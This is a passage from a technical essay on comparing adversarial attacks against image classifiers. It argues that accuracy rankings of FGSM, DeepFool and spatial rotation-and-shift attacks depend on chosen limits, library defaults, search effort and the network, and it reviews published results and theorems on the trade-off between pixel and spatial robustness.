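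Engstrom and colleagues raise two objections to ManiFool. Its geodesic distance is harder to interpret than an angle and a shift, since it doesn't show what the altered image looks like. More seriously, ManiFool relies on gradients, which failed badly in the group's own comparison of search methods. ManiFool's developers didn't check its distances against an exhaustive search, so nobody knows how close they are to the smallest possible ones. They are upper bounds, as DeepFool's are, but could be much looser.

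ADef, another method from 2018, extends the idea to displacements of individual pixels, the same kind of change that stAdv allows. It applies a series of small deformations to the image, each found with a gradient step, until the label changes. This makes it the closest geometric counterpart to DeepFool, which also stops when the label changes.

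## What one accuracy figure per attack leaves out

Papers that compare FGSM, DeepFool and a spatial attack often give one accuracy figure for each and call the attack with the lowest figure the strongest. Each figure depends on settings chosen by the experimenter or a software library's developers, and other reasonable settings can reverse the ranking.

### A published table with a spatial attack

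Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used a generative model to change attributes of a face, such as age or glasses. They attacked a network that labels photographs of faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy on clean test images. They compared their attacks with older ones on 500 test images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.6% |
| Rotation and shift, grid search | 41.0% |
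| PGD | 26.2% |
| Semantic, one attribute | 14.0% |
| Semantic, several attributes | 1.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner (slow optimisation), ℓ∞ | 0.0% |

To make the comparison fair, Joshi and colleagues gave the pixel attacks an ℓ∞ limit of 1.74, the largest pixel change that their own multi-attribute attack had made. An ℓ∞ limit doesn't apply to rotations, so they ran the spatial attack with the default parameters of Engstrom and colleagues.

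The 91.6% figure is poor evidence of how FGSM compares with rotation, although the table seems to show that rotating and shifting images is far more harmful. The limit of 1.74 is enormous. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows any image, and if they run from −1 to 1, it allows the attacker to turn every photograph plain grey. The Carlini-Wagner attack caused an error on every image within the same limit, so adversarial examples existed for all 500 and FGSM's single step missed most of them. A shorter step might have found more, since a one-step attack can do less damage as the step gets larger.

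The 41% also depends on how the network was trained. Joshi and colleagues mention varying the training images only by random horizontal flipping. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained without random cropping are more sensitive to shifts, so the same attack might have done less damage to a network trained with random cropping.

### A published table made with ART

In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) used ART to run FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but no spatial attack. They tested five networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost under FGSM and DeepFool.

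| Network | MNIST: FGSM / DeepFool | Fashion-MNIST: FGSM / DeepFool | CIFAR-10: FGSM / DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 68 / 91 | 54 / 76 | 24 / 27 |
| LeNet | 11 / 93 | 43 / 72 | 29 / 27 |
| Simple convolutional | 84 / 72 | 64 / 83 | 43 / 44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 / 96 | 65 / 54 | 3 / 11 |
| VGG11 | 4 / 93 | 60 / 78 | 31 / 31 |

Zarras et al. conclude that DeepFool had the largest effect across all the models. It reduced accuracy more than FGSM in 11 of the 15 cases, less in three, and equally in one. The paper also reports that LeNet lost 93 points on MNIST from a clean accuracy of 91%, which is impossible, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

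DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbations, so it should bring accuracy close to zero on any network. Yet the simple convolutional network still classified 24% of the MNIST images correctly after the attack. Zarras et al. attribute this to the network's simple decision boundaries. But the network misclassified only 4% of the clean images, so it must have classified at least 20% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. DeepFool evidently failed on these images, perhaps because it ran out of steps. More steps might have removed the network's apparent advantage.

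The PGD results also suggest that the attack settings affected the scores. On MNIST, the fully connected network lost 33 points of accuracy under PGD and 68 under FGSM. PGD normally does at least as much damage as FGSM within the same perturbation limit, so it probably had a smaller limit, or its steps were too few or too short. Zarras et al. acknowledge that fixed settings may have limited some attacks. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer complained that the second version of the manuscript lacked the attack settings. The published article has a paragraph on them.

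### Search effort and the stopping rule

A single figure doesn't show how thoroughly the attack searched. Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.69% and 2.80% for the same network and allowed set by using two different searches. The better search may also depend on the transformation. When Joshi and colleagues used one generative model to change three attributes of a face in their semantic attacks, accuracy was between 1% and 3% under their optimisation method and between 81% and 89% under the worst of ten random draws. With another model and five attributes, it was 70.4% under optimisation and 32.8% under random draws. Reporting only the optimisation results would make the second set of changes look much less harmful than it is.

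The stopping rule matters too, because it determines how far past the decision boundary an image ends up. Zarras et al. also report the average probability that each network assigns to the correct label. The results below are for the fully connected network on MNIST.

| | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92% | 91% |
| FGSM | 24% | 24% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 38% |

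DeepFool caused more errors than FGSM, but the network gave the correct label a higher average probability under DeepFool than under FGSM. This fits the way DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the correct label and a wrong one are almost equally probable. A reader who saw only the accuracies could conclude that DeepFool did more harm in every respect.

A one-step attack can also have a different stopping rule. An older version of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* includes an attack that moves the image along the gradient and enlarges the step until the label changes. By default, it tries 1,000 step sizes up to a maximum of 1. ART's FGSM can also search for the smallest successful step, but this option is off by default. With the option on and the other settings unchanged, it tries at most three sizes, because the increment is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3.

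### Which images count, and what happens to them

The way successes are counted can make an attack look successful when it did nothing. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM and six related attacks on medical images, with ℓ∞ limits from 2/255 to 32/255. For the transformer networks they tested, the correlation between success rate and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation was only 0.01. They conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure of robustness, which is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it. They counted every misclassified image as a success, and they used networks trained on ImageNet but not on the medical images. Many images may have been misclassified before any attack, and these would count as successes at every perturbation size.

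Low clean accuracy causes a similar problem in the results of Zarras et al. FGSM lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only three points, but its clean accuracy was 18%, so there were few correct predictions for the attack to change. ART's FGSM also uses the network's own predictions as labels unless the experimenter supplies the correct ones, so, like DeepFool, it can turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

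Clipping and rounding can change the attacked images before they reach the network. Clipping moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. On MNIST, nearly every pixel is black or white, so FGSM can change most pixels in only one direction. If it raises a white pixel from 1.0 to 1.3, clipping restores the original value. When FGSM raises and lowers pixels equally often, clipping cancels about half the changes. Without clipping, the network receives values that ordinary image files can't store, and the measured accuracy may be lower than an attacker could achieve with real images.

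Saving an attacked image with 8 bits per value rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, which mostly affects small changes. If the original image also had 8 bits per value, any change smaller than about 0.002 disappears. The DeepFool changes that Zheng made on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.12, or about 0.0022 per value if spread evenly over the image, so rounding would erase or distort much of such a change. An FGSM change of 0.03 would only shift to 8/255, or about 0.031.

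Testing the images on a different network can also hide differences between attacks. In the experiments of Curl and colleagues, FGSM had an average success rate of 91.5% on the networks its images were designed to fool, compared with at least 97.7% for the five attacks that take several steps. On other networks, all six had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. An unknown number of errors on clean images inflates all these rates.

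### The toolbox's default settings

An experimenter who sets no parameters gets the defaults. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists these for the three attacks:

| Attack | Default settings |
|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, one step from the original image |
| DeepFool | at most 100 steps, overshoot of 0.000001, gradients for the ten most likely classes |
| Rotation and shift | maximum angle 0°, maximum shift 0%, one angle and one shift per direction |

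By default, the spatial attack has only one candidate, a rotation of 0° and a shift of 0%. It should therefore return every image unchanged, and a table made with the defaults would make the attack look harmless, with accuracy under attack equal to clean accuracy. Raising only the maximum rotation and maximum shift is not enough, because the grid would still contain just one angle and one shift in each direction.

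FGSM's default limit of 0.3 is common for MNIST but too large for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, it is almost ten times the customary 8/255 and exceeds the level at which, as Carlini and colleagues noted, most images are unrecognisable. Many of the misclassified images would therefore not count as adversarial examples.

DeepFool's default overshoot is 20,000 times smaller than the original 0.02. The smaller overshoot hardly matters when the experimenter tests the images directly on the attacked network, but it makes the changes to the images even easier to undo by rounding or filtering.

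The spatial attack's default settings leave images unchanged, so the experimenter has to choose settings for at least one of the three attacks. A table of default results therefore doesn't reflect ordinary use, though there is some merit in using defaults to prevent experimenters from tuning their favourite attack.

Defaults also differ between libraries and within them. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks* includes a fast gradient attack with a documented default limit of 0.07 in ℓ2. ART's limit of 0.3 in ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 change of up to 16.6 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 200 times as much if both limits refer to pixel values from 0 to 1. ART's composite attack, which combines several kinds of change, has default limits of 10° for rotation and 8/255 for pixel changes, whereas ART's separate attacks have defaults of 0° and 0.3.

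Published experiments may use very different values. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System* (2023) attacked a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 using FGSM with ε = 0.007, because the changes are hard to see at that size, and reports a success rate of 65.75%. ART's default ε is about 43 times as large. The paper's DeepFool runs had a maximum of 50 steps and an overshoot of 0.02. A table of default results therefore describes how one version of one library behaves, which is useful to its users but doesn't establish how the attacks are normally used.

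### How two reasonable choices reverse the order

In an invented example, two experimenters test the same CIFAR-10 network on the same images with the same software. The first lets FGSM change each pixel value by up to the customary 8/255 and limits rotations to 10°, because larger rotations look unnatural. The second limits FGSM to 4/255 to make the pixel changes harder to see, but allows rotations of up to 30°, because people still recognise the objects.

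| Invented results | FGSM | DeepFool, no size limit | Rotation, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimenter: 8/255 and 10° | 28% | 1% | 55% |
| Second experimenter: 4/255 and 30° | 45% | 1% | 20% |

The first experimenter would conclude that FGSM is stronger than rotation, and the second would conclude the opposite. Both ran the attacks correctly, and the network is equally vulnerable in both experiments. The attacks rank differently only because the experimenters allowed different amounts of change. DeepFool comes first in both rows because it had no limit. If the experimenters counted only DeepFool changes within their pixel limits, it might not come first.

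### Sampling error and overlap

Even with identical settings, a different sample of test images would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Sampling error makes an accuracy of 30% on 1,000 images uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points either way. With 100 images, the margin is nine points. In Joshi and colleagues' table, the spatial attack's 41% came from 500 images and has a margin of 4.3 points, so sampling error can't explain its gap of almost 15 points to PGD.

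Repeating an attack on the same images can reveal randomness in the attack or in training, but only more images can reduce the sampling error. Zarras et al. ran every attack five times and averaged the results. DeepFool, and FGSM without a random start, should give practically the same result each time if the network and images stay the same.

When two attacks use the same images, the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracy figures also depends on how many of those images the network misclassifies under both attacks. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 clean images correctly, and its accuracy on them is 30% under FGSM and 33% under a spatial attack. The table shows two possible overlaps that give these figures.

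| Invented results for 1,000 images | Almost complete overlap | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified under both attacks | 670 | 469 |
| Misclassified under FGSM only | 30 | 231 |
| Misclassified under the spatial attack only | 0 | 201 |
| Difference in accuracy | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% margin for the difference | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Correctly classified under both attacks | 30% | 9.9% |

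If the two attacks' successes overlap almost completely, FGSM is reliably ahead by about three points, and an attacker who can already use FGSM gains nothing from the spatial attack. If their successes are independent, the difference could easily be due to chance, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 9.9% of the images correctly classified. The two accuracy figures are the same in both cases. Even attacks with equal accuracy may fool the network on quite different images.

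Engstrom and colleagues report that combining spatial and pixel changes seems to have a cumulative effect on accuracy, which suggests that the two kinds of attack are not interchangeable. But they applied both changes to the same image, and together the changes can cause an error that neither would cause alone. The result therefore doesn't measure how many images are misclassified under both attacks when each is applied separately. An experimenter can measure this overlap by recording the outcome of each attack on every image, rather than only the overall accuracy.

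### What the figure does support

An accuracy figure applies to one network, one set of images and one attack configuration. Joshi and colleagues report 41% accuracy, which means that for about 59% of the 500 faces, the search found a rotation and shift that made the network choose the wrong label. This result matters to anyone deploying that network where cameras may be tilted, even if they don't know how the attack ranks against FGSM.

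Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a low figure is stronger evidence than a high one. The 41% shows a real weakness, but FGSM's 91.6% in the same table is almost no evidence that the network resists pixel changes.

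## Why a limit on pixel change cannot be converted into an angle or a shift

The pixel change that a shift or rotation causes depends on the picture, so no fixed rule can convert a limit on pixel change into an angle or a shift. If a pixel change of 8/255 were always equivalent to, say, a rotation of 12°, everyone could test FGSM and a spatial attack at the same size. Without such a rule, two experimenters who choose different limits for pixel changes and for rotations can rank the two attacks in opposite orders.

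### One shift, many pixel changes

When an image moves sideways by a distance d, each pixel takes the value that was d pixels away. If the values vary smoothly, the new value differs from the old one by about d times the slope, the difference between neighbouring pixels. For a small shift, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is then roughly

d · √(sum of the squared slopes)

High-contrast images therefore change more than low-contrast ones under the same shift. The table gives exact results for 32 by 32 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, assuming the software fills the uncovered border by continuing the pattern.

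| Image | ℓ2 change, one-pixel shift | ℓ∞ change, one-pixel shift | Shift at which the ℓ∞ change reaches 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour | 0 | 0 | never |
| Smooth ramp from 0.1 (left) to 0.9 (right) | 1.43 | 0.026 | 1.2 pixels |
| Left half black, right half white | 9.8 | 1 | 0.03 pixels |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide | 55.4 | 1 | 0.03 pixels |

In the half-black, half-white image, the shift changes only the column next to the edge. This column has 32 pixels with three channels each, so 96 values change by 1, and the L2 distance between the original and shifted images is √96, or about 9.8. In the striped image, all 3,072 values change by 1, so the distance is √3,072, or about 55.4.

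FGSM with ε = 8/255 changes any of these images by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. The one-pixel shift changes the ramp by less than that, but it changes the half-and-half image by over five times as much and the stripes by 32 times as much. Xiao and colleagues do not limit stAdv by a pixel norm for the same reason. They note that moving an image by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance although people see the same picture.

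As the last column of the table shows, a limit of 8/255 would correspond to a shift of 1.2 pixels on the ramp, 0.03 pixels on a sharp edge and any distance on a uniform image.

Even for a single image, a larger shift does not always produce a larger pixel change. Shifting the one-pixel-wide vertical stripes sideways by half a pixel turns the whole image grey, an ℓ2 change of 27.7. A one-pixel shift produces a change of 55.4, but a two-pixel shift produces none because the stripes line up again. Shifting the same image up or down also changes nothing.

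The pixel change caused by a rotation also depends on the image. It varies with the contrast along each pixel's circular path, and pixels further from the centre move further. Rotating concentric rings by 30° about their centre barely changes the image, whereas the same rotation changes most of a fine checkerboard.

The size of the change also depends on what fills the pixels that the shift leaves empty. With the black filling of Engstrom and colleagues, shifting a uniformly white image by one pixel would change it by 9.8 instead of 0, while a black image would stay the same.

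Attack limits apply to each image separately, so the average pixel change that a one-pixel shift causes across a dataset is not a reliable conversion rate. If half the images were uniform and half were like the half-and-half image, the average would be 4.9, which is wrong for every image in the set.

### Neither allowed set contains the other

The attacks would be easier to compare if every altered image allowed under one limit were also allowed under the other.

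Rotations and shifts cannot reproduce all the changes FGSM can make. If a uniform grey image is extended past its border with the same grey, every rotation, shift and flow field leaves it unchanged, because each new pixel is an average of identical old ones. FGSM raises or lowers pixel values by 8/255, and no movement of pixels can produce that result, however large the angle or shift.

The FGSM set doesn't contain the shifts either. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. Here a larger limit would eventually include the shifts, but it would also include images that no longer show anything. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can already turn any image uniformly grey, but moving a black-and-white edge by a whole pixel requires ε = 1, which allows every possible image.

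An ℓ2 limit has the same problem. The half-and-half image needs a limit of 9.8, almost 20 times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The stripes need a limit of 55.4, which is the largest distance possible, that between an all-black and an all-white image.

The two sets overlap on some images. The shifted ramp, for example, lies within 8/255 of the original, so a pixel attack could produce it. But this overlap is not enough to rank the attacks.

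### When one attack is stronger on every model

Let A(x) and B(x) be the sets of altered images that two attacks may produce from an image x. If A(x) contains B(x) for every x, and the first attack searches its set fully, then it finds an error whenever the second does. Accuracy on every model is therefore at least as low under the first attack as under the second. In this case, we say that the first attack dominates the second.

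Containment is also necessary for the result to hold for every classifier. If B(x) includes an image x′ that is not in A(x), a classifier that is wrong only on x′ would resist the first attack on x but fail against the second.

Some comparisons pass this test. A full search of all images within 8/255 succeeds whenever FGSM at 8/255 does, and a full search of rotations combined with shifts succeeds whenever a search of rotations alone does. DeepFool without a size limit is allowed to produce any image, so its set contains those of FGSM and the spatial attacks, but it doesn't search that set fully.

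FGSM and the spatial attacks fail the test, so the order can reverse from one model to the next. Two simple classifiers show this. They sort greyscale images with vertical stripes one pixel wide into two classes:

| | Light stripes | Dark stripes | Left-hand column | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.92 | 0.12 | light | 0.52 |
| Class B | 0.88 | 0.08 | dark | 0.48 |

The column classifier uses only the left column of the image and outputs A if that column's average value is above 0.5. The brightness classifier outputs A if the average value of the whole image is above 0.5. Both classify every clean image correctly.

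FGSM with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) can lower the left-hand column of a class A image from 0.92 to 0.89, which doesn't change the column classifier's output. But it can also lower the average brightness from 0.52 to 0.49, which changes the brightness classifier's output to B. A sideways shift by one pixel replaces the light left-hand column with a dark one and leaves the average the same, so it changes the column classifier's output but not the brightness classifier's. Class B images behave in the same way, with light and dark exchanged.

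| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Brightness | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Both classifiers are linear with two classes, so FGSM finds the worst change within its limit, and the results for shifts hold for every shift in the range. A weak search therefore cannot explain the reversal. DeepFool's distances agree with the FGSM results. Its ℓ∞ version would need a change of 0.42 to reach the column classifier's boundary, but only 0.02 to reach the brightness classifier's.

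### Trained networks also reverse the order

Real networks show the same reversal when trained against different attacks. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. They used 20-step PGD as the pixel attack and a grid of 12 angles and five shifts in each of two directions, or 300 combinations, as the spatial attack. These are their CIFAR-10 results.

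| Network | No attack | PGD | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ changes | 84.92% | 56.63% | 18.51% |
| Trained on rotations and shifts | 94.91% | 0.01% | 81.98% |

The spatial attack is far stronger on the network trained on ℓ∞ changes, but PGD is stronger by 82 percentage points on the network trained on rotations and shifts. The gaps are even larger on MNIST, where the ℓ∞-trained network has 96.07% accuracy under PGD and 0.58% under the spatial attack, while the network trained on rotations and shifts has 0.07% and 97.48%.

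Rowe and colleagues also report that ℓ∞ attacks were stronger than spatial ones on all the networks not specialised in either. This is true for the limits they chose, but a smaller ε or a larger angle could change it. They used PGD, and FGSM usually does less damage within the same limit. FGSM would therefore probably look even weaker than the spatial attack on the network trained on ℓ∞ changes, and the ℓ∞ attack's lead on the other networks might shrink.

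Engstrom and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes also helps against rotations and shifts.

| Accuracy | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
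| Full grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |

On MNIST, training a network to resist pixel changes cut its accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts from 26.02% to 1.20%. Shifts caused most of this drop, since accuracy under rotations alone hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the same training raised accuracy under the full grid from 2.80% to 6.02% but lowered it under shifts alone and under rotations alone, so the small rise is poor evidence of protection. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes is largely independent of robustness to rotations and shifts.

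The bottom row shows how a weak search could hide this result. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network appears slightly more resistant to spatial attacks than the ordinary one under the gradient search, but the grid search found errors on almost all the images where the gradient search had found none.

A network's design can also change the ranking. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that networks whose internal features rotate along with the image were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites this result and observes that research on such invariance has mostly involved designing a new architecture for each kind of transformation. A spatial attack that looks strong on a regular network may therefore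 look weak on a rotation-equivariant one.

### stAdv against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv, FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks with three kinds of adversarial training. The training used ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates for the networks trained on PGD examples.

| PGD-trained network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
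|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

stAdv fooled every network more often than the pixel attacks did. The paper's text overstates the contrast, however. It puts FGSM and Carlini-Wagner below 10% against all the defences, although the ResNet-32 results are above 20%, and it puts stAdv above 30%, although model C is below.

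These results reflect how the networks were trained. Their training included changes like FGSM's but no displaced images, so they had a defence against FGSM but not against stAdv. A network trained on displaced images might well reverse the order of the two attacks, as the network trained on rotations did in the experiments of Rowe and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether Xiao and colleagues made the adversarial images on the defended networks or on undefended ones. The success rates suggest they used undefended networks, in which case the table measures how well the attacks transfer to defended ones. stAdv has no fixed size limit and succeeded almost every time on undefended networks, so a direct attack on a defended network would probably succeed on far more than half the images.

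Another defence in the same paper replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block. According to Xiao and colleagues, this restored accuracy to as much as about 70% on FGSM images and about 80% on Carlini-Wagner images. On stAdv images, accuracy reached only 45.12% and 50.12% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Averaging can cancel pixel noise, but it doesn't move displaced content back. On MNIST, though, accuracy on stAdv images ranged from 59.00% to 79.71%, so stAdv doesn't consistently withstand averaging better than FGSM. When Xiao and colleagues built the averaging step into the network and attacked it again, stAdv succeeded nearly every time.

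### Using both attacks at once

An attacker could try both kinds of change on each image and keep whichever works, or apply both to the same image, first moving it and then changing its pixel values. Rowe and colleagues call these the union and the composition of the attacks. If the composition includes the option of not moving the image, it can produce every image that either attack can produce alone, so a full search of it is at least as strong as either attack.

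| Network of Rowe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD | Rotation and shift | Either one (union) | Both together (composition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ changes | 56.63% | 18.51% | 11.19% | 4.49% |
| Trained on all three kinds of example | 54.00% | 76.01% | 53.53% | 40.24% |

The second network trained on pixel changes, spatial changes and compositions of the two, chosen at random for each image.

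The union column shows how often the two attacks fool the network on the same images. Of the images that the first network classified correctly when clean, it still classified 67% correctly under PGD and 22% under the spatial attack. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, the network would classify 12.3% of all test images correctly under both, close to the measured 11.19%. On this network, then, knowing that one attack fails on an image barely helps predict whether the other will.

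If PGD and the spatial attack succeeded independently on the second network, its accuracy against both attacks combined would be about 49%. The measured accuracy is 53.53%, barely below the 54.00% for PGD alone, so PGD also succeeded on almost every image where the spatial attack did. The overlap between two attacks therefore also depends on the network.

Engstrom and colleagues found that combining PGD changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. For example, if pixel changes alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and a rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. This pattern cannot hold without limit, because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

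An attacker who can use the full pixel change together with the full rotation and shift has more freedom than one who can use only one of the two. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) removed this advantage by splitting the limits. For example, if the attacker uses 40% of the allowed rotation and shift, only 60% of the allowed pixel change remains. They tested these mixed attacks on networks trained against both kinds of change.

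| Network and kinds of change | Accuracy when the attacker picks one kind | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two pixel norms gave the attacker little advantage. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it gives none on a linear classifier, because half of one pixel change plus half of another moves the score by the average of their effects, which cannot exceed the larger effect.

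The damage from a spatial change is not proportional to its size. Moving an object by one pixel may do most of the damage of a three-pixel shift, which leaves most of the combined limit for pixel changes. Using a given share of the angle limit is therefore not equivalent to using the same share of the pixel limit, even when the experimenter has fixed both limits in advance.

### Whether one network can resist both attacks

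Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict between the two kinds of robustness is nearly unavoidable for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each weak feature has mean η · y, where η = α/√d, and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of many predicts it well.

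A pixel attack with ε = 2η can move the average of every weak feature from +η to −η, so that together they indicate the wrong label, but it hardly affects the strong feature. The spatial attack can move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones, where its value near 1 is hard to distinguish from the values of dozens of features with a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier that reads only the strong feature therefore resists the pixel attack and fails against the spatial one. Another classifier could ignore the N positions and add up the remaining weak features, in which case it would resist the spatial attack and fail against the pixel attack. The theorem says that no classifier of any kind can do well against both:

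average of the two error rates ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks as N grows, so the lowest possible average error approaches 50%. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with α = 2, at least 200 weak features and N = 49, the number of positions that shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can reach. One classifier has an error rate of at most 8% under the pixel attack, and another has at most 5% under the spatial attack. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

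Rowe and colleagues later proved a related result for compositions, where an attacker applies both changes to the same example. In a similar dataset, a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy on clean data, but none can exceed 50% against this attacker.

Both proofs rest on assumptions that images don't meet. In the proofs, the weak features are interchangeable, so a shift matters only because it moves the strong one. In a photograph, a shift moves everything, and the object keeps its shape and remains easy to find. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

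Their experiments suggest a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, they limited pixel attacks to ε = 4/255 and spatial attacks to rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy under pixel attacks but only about 9% under spatial attacks, a figure inferred from its reported average over both. For a network trained only on spatial changes, the corresponding figures were 0.0% and about 83%.

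A third network was trained on whichever of the two changes was worse for each image. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could pick either kind, only about five percentage points below the specialist's 71.0%. On MNIST, the loss was about eight points, from 91.4% to 83.8%. With 1,000 test images, each figure is uncertain by two to three points. One network can thus resist both attacks fairly well, with some loss of accuracy.

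*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) studies a related trade-off, but with random rotations and shifts instead of the worst ones an attacker could find. Its theoretical dataset also has one strong feature and many weak ones, but the strong feature matches the label only with probability p and stays in place when the image rotates. The weak features form a pattern of positive and negative signs, which rotation moves. The supplement limits the pixel attack to an ℓ∞ change of 4/√d, which is enough to reverse every weak feature's average.

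A classifier that reads only the strong feature has accuracy p under both changes, so up to that point there is no conflict. To do better on rotated examples, it has to use the weak features, which the pixel attack can reverse. Kamath and colleagues prove that if accuracy on randomly rotated examples is at least 1 − η (η is now simply an error rate), accuracy under the pixel attack is at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η) / p

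With p = 0.7, a classifier that gets 97% of the rotated examples right can get at most 58% right under the pixel attack.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them under PGD with ε = 8/255 and under random rotations of up to 180°.

| Training | No attack | PGD | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Random rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD examples | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
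| PGD examples made from rotated images | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| Gradual training on both | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

The first three rows show little trade-off. PGD training lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point compared with ordinary training, and the ordinary network had almost no resistance to PGD, so there was little to lose. The trade-off appears when one network is trained on both changes. That network scored 32.79% and 53.69%, well below the 44.88% and 83.78% of the networks trained on only one.

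Kamath and colleagues provided better evidence by varying the size of the rotations and pixel changes used in training. Networks trained on larger rotations had decision boundaries closer to the unrotated images, and networks trained on larger pixel changes gave the same answer less often after a rotation. Rotation-equivariant networks also lost resistance to pixel changes as the training rotations grew, so a design that helps against rotation doesn't remove the conflict between resisting rotations and resisting pixel changes.

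The training method affects the size of the loss. The network in the last row of the table trained first on rotated images and then on both kinds of change, with the angles and pixel limits increasing in stages. It did better on all three measures than the network in the row above, but still fell short of the specialists.

### The objection that both changes are small

A pixel change of 8/255 and a 30° rotation are both small in the sense that people still recognise the image and its label stays the same, but this is not enough for a fair comparison. Many other pairs of limits, such as 2/255 and 5°, also meet this standard, and the attacks would rank differently under them. If "small" instead means hard to see, the pixel change qualifies but the rotation doesn't.

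Expressing each change as a share of the largest one that keeps the label doesn't work well either, because the largest rotation depends on what the image shows. If noise made a photograph unrecognisable at 0.2 per value, for example, a change of 8/255 would be about a sixth of that limit. A 30° rotation of a handwritten 6 would also be a sixth of its limit if people kept reading it as a 6 until it became a 9 at 180°. But people can still recognise a photograph of a ship upside down, so there is no limit to measure a 30° rotation against.

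Comparing a limit on pixel change with a limit on angle or shift requires a third measure that can score any altered image, however the attacker produced it. Equal scores would also have to reflect human judgments, such as that the changes are equally noticeable or that the images are equally likely to keep their labels. An experimenter could then apply the same limit on this measure to every attack.

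Even a perfect measure of this kind wouldn't rank the attacks in the same order for every model. If the common limit allowed a one-pixel shift and an ε between 0.02 and 0.42 on the striped images, the column classifier would fail only against the shift and the brightness classifier only against FGSM.

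## Image distances and human judgement as a common scale

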